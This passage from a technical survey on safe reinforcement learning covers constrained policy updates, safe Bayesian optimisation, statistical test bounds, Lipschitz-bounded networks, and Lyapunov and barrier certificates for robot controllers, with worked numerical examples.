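For G = 1, e = 100 and β = 80,000, every update takes 40,000 episodes and raises the return by at least 0.0000016. At that rate, raising the return by 1 on a scale from −100 to 100 takes 26 billion episodes. The gradient shrinks closer to an optimum, so the same improvement takes even more episodes there. Reducing the gradient to length κ takes on the order of 1/κ⁴ episodes. The guarantee applies to the actual algorithm, with constants that anyone can compute in advance, but training this way is far too slow for a physical robot.

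### Safe Gradient Flow

If reward and cost are separate signals, a step that improves the return can still raise the cost. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put the smoothness constant into the constraint itself. With f the negative return and g the cost minus its limit, each update of their method RL-SGF moves from θ to the point y that solves

minimise ∇f(θ)ᵀ(y − θ) + (1/2η)‖y − θ‖²

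subject to αg(θ) + ∇g(θ)ᵀ(y − θ) + (1/2η)‖y − θ‖² ≤ 0,

where η is the step size and α lies between 0 and 1. Both expressions are strongly convex in y, with constant 1/η, so strong convexity holds by construction in this subproblem. The permitted points form a ball around θ − η∇g(θ), and the solution is the point of that ball closest to the ordinary gradient step θ − η∇f(θ).

The safety proof takes one line. If g is β-smooth and η ≤ 1/β, then

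g(y) ≤ g(θ) + ∇g(θ)ᵀ(y − θ) + (1/2η)‖y − θ‖² ≤ (1 − α)g(θ).

If θ is safe, g(θ) is zero or negative, so y is safe too, and the update uses up at most a fraction α of the slack. If θ is unsafe but the subproblem still has a solution, the violation shrinks by at least that fraction. The proof does not assume that f or g is convex, but the method converges only to KKT points. At a KKT point, the constraint holds and the gradient of the Lagrangian is zero for some multiplier λ ≥ 0, with λ = 0 if there is slack. Such a point may be only a local optimum.

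Mestres and colleagues assume that rewards and costs are bounded, and that the gradient of log π is bounded and Lipschitz for all real parameters. They describe the constant that limits the step size as the Lipschitz constant of the cost, but the proof requires the Lipschitz constant of the cost's gradient. Their follow-up, *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025), states this correctly.

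Both papers also give a formula for the number of episodes that makes an update safe with a chosen probability. In the first paper's navigation task, a simulated robot moves around five obstacles for about 50 steps. The policy has 800 parameters, and a derivative of log π can be as large as 10. For a 90% chance that a single update of length up to 1 is safe in this task, the formula gives more than 2 trillion episodes, while the experiment used 100.

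The step size has a similar problem. For this task and its short horizon, the bound for smoothing policies gives a β of at least 4,100, so it can only guarantee safety for step sizes below 0.00025. Mestres and colleagues used 0.5, which their theorem covers only if the true β is below 2.

The method nevertheless worked well. The table gives the percentage of policies produced during training that had an estimated cost within the limit, averaged over five runs. The wheeled robot usually started from an unsafe policy.

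| Method | Simple robot | Wheeled robot |
|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, multiplier starting at 0 | 26.68 | 2.17 |
| Primal-dual, multiplier starting at 4 | 85.37 | 83.28 |
| CPO | 99.88 | 99.72 |
| RL-SGF | 99.96 | 99.83 |

For the simple robot, the last two rows correspond to about nine and three unsafe policies out of 7,500. RL-SGF also earned a higher return with both robots than this version of CPO, which used the identity matrix instead of the Fisher matrix. With 400 episodes per update, RL-SGF produced no unsafe policies, and with 10 episodes, fewer than 0.4% of its policies were unsafe. Mestres and colleagues take this as a sign that their bounds may be conservative for this task.

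The follow-up reuses episodes from earlier policies, weighting each by how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce it than the policy that generated it. The weight is a product over all time steps. If every policy gives every action a probability of at least ν, the weight for an episode of T + 1 steps is at most ν^−(T+1), which is about 2 × 10¹⁵ for ν = 0.5 and 51 steps. In the experiments, Mestres and colleagues clipped the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2. This made learning much faster, but it biases the estimates, so the safety theorem no longer applies.

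The follow-up also enforces bounded parameters, by adding the constraint ‖θ‖² ≤ C to each subproblem.

### When the constant is a guess

The cart with one gain shows the effect a guess can have. Suppose the limit on its total cost is 10 and a designer rewards larger gains k, with f = −6k. At k = 1 the cost is 2 and its slope is 2. The designer also measures a curvature of 6 there and sets η = 1/6 and α = 0.5.

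The subproblem then moves the gain to 1.87 and predicts a cost of at most 6. The true cost is 18.3, because the curvature rises steeply as the gain approaches 2. The correct constant for costs up to 10 is 7,300. With that constant, the update is safe but moves the gain by only 0.0008.

The designer could have calculated the right constant here, because the equation for the cart is known. For a network controlling a real robot, a proof often shows only that some constant exists, for instance because a continuous function has a maximum on a closed and bounded set.

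Such a constant can be enough for convergence. Under further assumptions, the follow-up by Mestres and colleagues proves convergence with step sizes that shrink towards zero, such as 1/i at update i. Whatever β is, these step sizes eventually fall below 1/β. But guaranteeing safety at every update requires a step size below 1/β from the start. With step sizes of 1/i and a β of 4,100, the guarantee covers none of the first 4,100 updates, which take the largest steps.

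The CPO bound, by contrast, can be computed before training, because γ and δ are known and ε can't exceed 1/(1−γ) for costs between 0 and 1, but it is too large to be useful. A guarantee for every update needs constants that are both known and small enough to allow learning. Among the methods in this section, steps based on smoothing policies come closest to meeting this requirement, but only for simple policies and with billions of episodes.

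### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Engineers who tune a controller on a real machine can run only a few trials, perhaps a few dozen. Safe Bayesian optimisation models statistically how the cost depends on a few controller settings, and tries only settings for which the upper end of the cost's confidence interval is below the limit. The model is usually a Gaussian process, whose kernel k(z, z′) describes how closely the values at two points z and z′ are related.

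The intervals rest on an assumption about the unknown function. It must belong to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a set of functions built from the kernel, and its norm in that space must be at most B. The norm is larger for functions that vary more sharply. For the common squared exponential kernel with height 1 and length scale ℓ, the assumption implies

|f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ (B/ℓ)‖z − z′‖.

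A known B is therefore a global Lipschitz assumption with a known constant.

A simplified version of the method, without noise and with only a Lipschitz constant, can classify unsafe gains as safe if the constant is too low. Suppose an engineer tests the cart at a gain of k = 1, finds a cost of 2 and a slope of 2, and multiplies the slope by a safety factor of six to get L = 12. With a cost limit of 10, the method classifies all gains up to 1 + 8/12 = 1.67 as safe. The engineer tries 1.67 and measures a cost of 6.8, which is within the limit. The remaining slack of 3.2 allows a further increase of 0.27, to k = 1.93, but the cost there is 37, far above the limit.

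The violation was the first evidence that the constant of 12 was too low. Between the first two tests, the cost had risen by only 7.2 per unit of gain. Measured values can show that a Lipschitz constant or a norm bound is too low, but never that it is high enough, because the function can always rise more steeply between or beyond the tested points.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the same assumption to a robot's unknown dynamics. It starts from an approximate model, such as a simulator, and assumes a known bound B on the RKHS norm of the model's error. It also requires a starting policy that is safe, with some margin, under all dynamics that the bound allows. The method draws many possible dynamics from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays below a tightened limit in every draw. If B is correct and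 there are enough draws, at least one is close to the true dynamics with high probability, so an accepted policy is also safe on the robot.

Setting B very high to be on the safe side is expensive. The number of draws that the theorem requires is at least

ln δ / ln(1 − e^(−nB²/2)),

where n is the number of state variables and δ is now the permitted probability of failure. For n = 4 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 21 draws for B = 1, about 8,900 for B = 2 and about 240 trillion for B = 4. The full formula has a further term that raises these numbers. Vignola and colleagues call the bound conservative and find that far fewer draws are enough in practice. They report safe learning both in simulation and on a real robot. For larger problems they replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, which the safety theorem does not cover.

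They also assume normally distributed noise because, under a weaker noise assumption, the proof would need Lipschitz dynamics and policies, and the number of episodes needed to find a near-optimal policy would grow exponentially with episode length.

Vignola and colleagues argue that safe exploration requires some prior knowledge, because without it no policy can be considered safe before the first trial. They use B for the mismatch between a simulator and the real system. An engineer can measure that mismatch where the robot has already operated, but the guarantee holds only if the measured value is also valid for states and actions the robot has not yet tried.

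## Certifying the finished policy instead of the training

An engineer can also examine only the policy that training produced. Tests can bound how often the policy violates its limit, and a mathematical proof can sometimes rule out violations. Neither approach needs convexity or a Lipschitz constant in θ, because the weights no longer change.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a policy runs for n independent episodes without a violation. If its true violation rate were p, the probability of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the upper bound

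p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

with 95% confidence. So 3,000 clean episodes support a violation rate below 0.1%. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the corresponding figures for small robot experiments, which are 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of weights or the dimension of the state. But a violation rate of 0.1% may be too high, since a robot that runs 100 episodes a day would violate its limit about every ten days. Supporting a rate of one in a million takes three million episodes without a violation.

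If some episodes contain violations, the Clopper-Pearson bound replaces 3/n. It is the violation rate at which the probability of observing at most the recorded number of violations is 5%. It holds for any number of episodes, unlike the usual normal approximation, which gives an interval of width zero when no violations are observed. For a policy that has to perform several tasks, *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes such a bound for each task separately.

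A CMDP limits the expected cost instead of the violation rate. If the cost of an episode lies between 0 and M, then by Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence, the expected cost exceeds the average measured over n episodes by at most M√(ln 20/(2n)). With M = 100 and n = 3,000, this margin is 2.2, so a measured average of 7 is enough to certify a limit of 10.

All these bounds assume a policy chosen before the test. *Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* (2026) explicitly states its bound for one fixed policy. Suppose training saved 100 policies, each with a violation rate of 1%, and an engineer tests each for 300 episodes. About five will have a clean record by luck. Whoever picks one of these five has to test it again on new episodes or use a stricter confidence level for all 100 tests. Any further training also voids the result, because a single update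 can turn a walking robot's policy into one that falls.

The episodes must also be independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials can be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous operation. If 3,000 episodes were spread over 30 days and each day's conditions alone decided the outcome, the engineer effectively has 30 trials and a bound of 9.5%. Finally, the policy must be used under the same conditions as in the test.

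*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of test to twelve trained policies in three simulated tasks, with 10,000 episodes per policy and condition. An episode counted as a failure if the robot did not complete its task or if its total cost exceeded 100. A policy passed if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%. The table gives these bounds for the condition without added noise. TRPO is a trust-region method like CPO but without a cost limit, and "Lag" marks versions with a multiplier.

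| Training method | Ant | Car | Point mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 99.3% | 20.4% | 11.3% |
| PPO-Lag | 81.8% | 14.5% | 8.4% |
| TRPO | 99.9% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| TRPO-Lag | 1.0% | 5.1% | 3.3% |

Two policies passed. A third, the TRPO-Lag policy for the car, failed in 4.6% of its episodes, and its bound would have been about 4.9% if this had been the only test. But GS and colleagues also tested each policy under eight noise settings and wanted 90% confidence in all nine results together. They therefore used a stricter confidence level for each result, which raised the bound to 5.1%.

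The PPO-Lag result for the ant shows why such tests are necessary. The policy was trained for an average cost of 25, but almost 80% of the test episodes had a cost above 100, so the average cost in testing must have been at least 79.

### Networks with bounded input sensitivity

Testing covers only the states visited in the test episodes. To extend a result to nearby states, an engineer needs to know how fast the policy's action can change as the observed state changes. This maximum rate is the policy's Lipschitz constant with respect to the observed state, not the weights.

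Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) note in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* that computing a policy network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so people use upper bounds. The simplest is the product of the layers' norms. A layer's norm is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

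The product of the layer norms can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Suppose a first layer multiplies two inputs by 2 and 0.5, a ReLU follows, and a second layer multiplies the results by 0.5 and 2. Each layer has norm 2, so the bound is 4, but the true constant is 1 because the scalings cancel. With ten such blocks in a row, the bound is about a million and the true constant is still 1.

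Some architectures enforce a Lipschitz bound throughout training. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. The newer Sandwich layer combines two matrices and an activation so that the layer as a whole never increases the distance between two inputs, though its individual matrices may. Barbara and colleagues compared both with ordinary networks.

On a task that involved swinging up a pendulum and balancing it, a Sandwich network with a Lipschitz bound of 4 scored −157, against −153 for an unrestricted network. When measurements were delayed by a tenth of a second, only the bounded policy could still hold the pendulum upright. Lowering the bound to 3 hurt performance, probably because the best swing-up involves abrupt changes of torque. In Pong, networks with spectral normalisation and a bound of 20 or less never learned to win, whereas Sandwich networks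 worked with much lower bounds.

*Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) also applies spectral normalisation to walking humanoids. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), the main purpose of earlier work of this kind was to reduce oscillating movements, not to certify safety.

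The trade-off is much worse for language models. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 145 million weights to predict internet text. With a Lipschitz bound below 10, accuracy was 21%, compared with 39.4% for an unrestricted model. Matching the unrestricted model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. A bound that large is useless as a guarantee, though it is probably a poor measure of the model's actual sensitivity. On a large batch of text, the largest activation in the model with this bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unrestricted one.

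A policy can have low sensitivity and still be unsafe. For example, a policy that always drives straight ahead has a Lipschitz constant of zero but hits any obstacle in the road. Small differences can also build up from step to step, as they do in chaotic systems. Certificates avoid this build-up by using a single-step condition that guarantees safety for the whole run if it holds in every state.

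### Checking a condition on a grid

Suppose some quantity m(x) must not be negative in any state x. An engineer computes m at the points of a grid and finds that it is at least 0.5 at each. If m is Lipschitz with constant 125 in the max-norm, which measures distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, m cannot fall below zero within 0.5/125 = 0.004 of a tested point. Each point therefore covers a cube with sides of 0.008, and covering a unit cube takes 125 points per dimension. That makes 15,625 points in two dimensions, about 244 million in four and 3.8 trillion in six.

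Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use such a grid to prove that a neural policy reaches a target without entering an unsafe region, with at least a required probability P. They train a second network V, whose value is positive everywhere, to meet three conditions:

- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
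- V is at least 1/(1 − P) in every unsafe state.
- At each step before the target, V falls on average by at least a fixed amount, as long as it is below 1/(1 − P).

V starts at no more than 1, and it must rise to at least 1/(1 − P) for the system to reach an unsafe state. Because V falls on average, the probability of such a rise is at most 1 − P.

The constant for the third condition is L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1), where L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of V, the dynamics and the policy. With L_V = L_f = 5 and L_π = 4, it is 125, as in the example above. A policy with L_π = 1 lowers it to 50, which reduces the four-dimensional grid to 6.25 million points. Policy architectures that bound L_π can therefore make verification take much less computation.

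L_V becomes large when the required probability P is high. For P = 99.9999%, V must rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones, so if these are a distance of 1 apart, L_V is at least 999,999. Badings and colleagues train the logarithm of V instead, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. With this change and tighter Lipschitz bounds, they verified policies at probabilities of up to 99.9999%. A test would need three million episodes without a failure to support the same probability.

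### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A Lyapunov function proves that a system returns to its target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. For the cart from the control section, V(x) = x² works. The next distance is (1 − k)x, so each step multiplies V by (1 − k)². V therefore falls from every starting position away from the target if the gain k is between 0 and 2.

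A barrier function h proves that a system stays in a safe region. It is zero or positive exactly in the safe states, and its rate of change must be at least −a·h for some constant a > 0. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. For a car approaching a wall, h can be the distance to the wall, which limits the car's speed to a·h. With a = 0.5 per second, a car 10 metres away may drive at up to 5 metres per second.

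For neural policies, the function V or h is often a network too, and a solver has to check the condition in every state of a continuous region. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give a version for a box-shaped region. For every state x in the box with V(x) below some level c, the next state x′ must also be in the box, and V(x′) must be lower than V(x) by at least a fixed fraction. Every run that starts in the box with V below c then stays there and converges to the target.

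The solver they describe, α,β-CROWN, works in three stages.

1. It uses gradient descent to look for a state that violates the condition. If it finds one, the certificate is wrong.
2. Otherwise, it encloses each operation in the calculation between two linear functions and combines these into a lower bound for the whole box.
3. If the bound is too loose to decide, it splits the box and repeats the second stage on the pieces, many thousands of them in parallel. If time runs out, the result is "unknown".

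The linear functions preserve the connection between the state and the action, which simpler methods lose because they track only a range for each number. With a gain of 0.618 and the cart between −1 and 1, the cart always moves closer to zero, and its next position is between −0.382 and 0.382. A method that tracks only ranges puts the action between −0.618 and 0.618. Adding this to the range for the cart gives a next position between −1.618 and 1.618, which is too wide to show that the cart moves closer.

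Using a curvature bound as well as a Lipschitz constant can tighten the check further, as in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026). *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) obtains the curvature bound by bounding each layer and smoothing the corners of the activation function.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the problem by using a ReLU network for V. Such a network divides the state space into regions with flat sides and is linear in each one, so checking a region's corners is enough to show that V is positive throughout it. The slope of V is also constant within each region, so the only difficult part left is the motion of the system under its controller. The program trains V, checks every region, adds any counterexamples to the training data and starts again.

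The table lists run times from 2025 and 2026. The times for *Hyperlyve* include training V. The others come from *Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* (2026), which used the general-purpose solver Z3, and *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025).

| System | Size | Certificate | Time |
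|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 2 state variables | Lyapunov (*Hyperlyve*) | 11 s |
| Two-joint robot arm with a neural controller | 4 state variables | Lyapunov (*Hyperlyve*) | 3,194 s |
| Epidemic in a network, no controller | 10 state variables | Lyapunov (*Hyperlyve*) | 77 s |
| Flexible robot arm | 3 to 5 variables per query | Neural barrier (Z3) | 5.35 s |
| System with random disturbances | 2 state variables | Neural barriers | 47 to 206 s |

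The robot arm is the hardest case with a learned controller. Its certificate covers joint angles of up to 22.5 degrees in either direction. Checking the finished V took 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN and another leading verifier failed to check the same function within an hour. The epidemic model has more variables but no neural controller, so it does not show that ten-dimensional learned controllers can be certified.

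### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis bounds the states a system can reach. Starting from a set of initial states, a program computes a set that is certain to contain every possible next state, then repeats the step from that new set. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the policy is safe for the number of steps computed. Li and colleagues' tutorial shows how α,β-CROWN can compute the sets for neural policies.

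Suppose an unknown push of up to 0.1 acts at every step on the cart with a gain of 0.618. If the cart starts within a distance r of the target, its next distance is at most 0.382r + 0.1. Starting from r = 1, this bound falls to 0.48, then 0.28, and settles near 0.16. Each range of possible positions lies inside the one before, so the proof here holds for all future steps and the cart never leaves the range from −1 to 1.

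Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes, for every state, the worst violation that disturbances can force even if the controller reacts as well as possible. Certifying a finished policy uses the same computation with the policy's own action in place of the best reaction. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, report that the standard grid-based method has been used in practice on systems with at most six dimensions. Newer methods train a network to estimate the worst violation, in one case from lidar data with 112 dimensions. Such an estimate can improve training, but it certifies the policy only after a solver has checked it, and Ganai and colleagues list this verification among the open challenges.

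### Objections to certificates

A proof about a policy relies on equations that describe the system, and those equations may be wrong. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) models a drone's motion with a small network trained to approximate the usual equations, so a proof of stability applies to the approximation. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) presents a controller that keeps an iron ball floating in a magnetic field. The solver dReal certified this controller, but it also depends on a model fitted to data.

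The usual reply is to prove the property for a whole range of models. Li and colleagues give a condition that covers every disturbance up to a given size. The cart tolerates a lot of error. If its motor is three times as strong as the designer assumed, it overshoots the target but still gets 15% closer at each step. At three and a half times, it gets 16% further away at each step. The certificate guarantees the property only if the real system falls within the assumed range, just as the guarantee in safe Bayesian optimisation depends on the assumed norm bound.

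Conditions can also change after the test. In the experiments of GS and colleagues, the TRPO-Lag policy for the point mass failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise and in 68% with 10% noise in both its sensors and its actions. The policy still passed with noise in the actions alone. The researchers therefore propose reporting a safe operating domain, the set of tested conditions under which the policy passes. Such a report helps only if the operator can tell when the robot leaves that domain.

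Another option is to monitor the policy during use, but this gives limited guarantees. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) sets an alarm threshold using a collection of successful runs. The threshold bounds the probability that a new successful run sets off a false alarm, but not the probability of missing a failure. This guarantee, too, assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the old ones.

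The main problem for proofs is the computing time they need in high dimensions. In *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), the time to certify a barrier with one hidden layer grows like Nᵈ for N neurons and d dimensions, so doubling the neurons takes about four times as long in two dimensions and 1,024 times as long in ten. Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so no method can be fast in every case unless P = NP. Particular cases can still be easy, and faster programs keep extending the range of problems that can be checked. Statistical tests avoid the problem but allow a small violation rate.

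For open-ended behaviour, it is often unclear what to prove. A Lyapunov function requires a target state, and a barrier function requires a formula for which states are safe. Nobody has a formula for which answers from a language model are harmful. Even in simple simulations, safety has to be defined carefully. GS and colleagues count an unfinished task as a failure because a policy could otherwise look perfectly safe by ending every episode immediately.

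Testing needs only a judge who can label each episode, so it still works here, but the bound applies to the judge's labels. If the judge notices only half of all harmful answers, 3,000 answers without a complaint support a harmful-answer rate below 0.2% instead of 0.1%. The share the judge misses may be unknown, and users who try to provoke harmful answers will not send the same questions as those used in the test.

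### What optimisation theory still contributes

A certificate can reject a bad policy but cannot produce a good one. Training determines how likely a policy is to pass, and the results of GS and colleagues suggest that the method matters a great deal. None of their six policies trained without a cost limit passed, and both that did came from the same method, TRPO-Lag. (They trained only one policy per method and task, so luck may have played a part.)

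To pass reliably, a policy also needs a true violation rate well below the certified limit. If certifying a rate below 0.1% requires 3,000 clean episodes, a policy with a true rate of exactly 0.1% passes only 5% of the time, one at 0.05% passes 22% of the time, and one at 0.01% passes 74% of the time. The solution of a constrained problem usually lies exactly on its limit, as with the delivery robot, so even perfect optimisation would mostly produce policies that fail the test. Engineers should therefore train with a stricter limit than the one they want to certify. Convergence theory can help them decide how much stricter, because it estimates how far the final policy is likely to be from the target.

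Better training also saves money because the engineer may need fewer candidates. An engineer who is prepared to test ten candidates needs about 5,300 clean episodes for each, instead of 3,000, to keep the overall risk of a wrong certificate at 5%. The increase in testing is modest, but ten training runs may cost far more than one.

Training also affects whether a solver can finish its proof. The bounds that α,β-CROWN computes are differentiable in the weights, so gradient steps can improve them during training. Li and colleagues recommend this because networks trained only on counterexamples can be hard to verify. This objective is not convex either, so training may get stuck. If it does, the solver fails to certify the policy and the engineer has to train again, but a false assumption about convexity has not put an unsafe policy into use.
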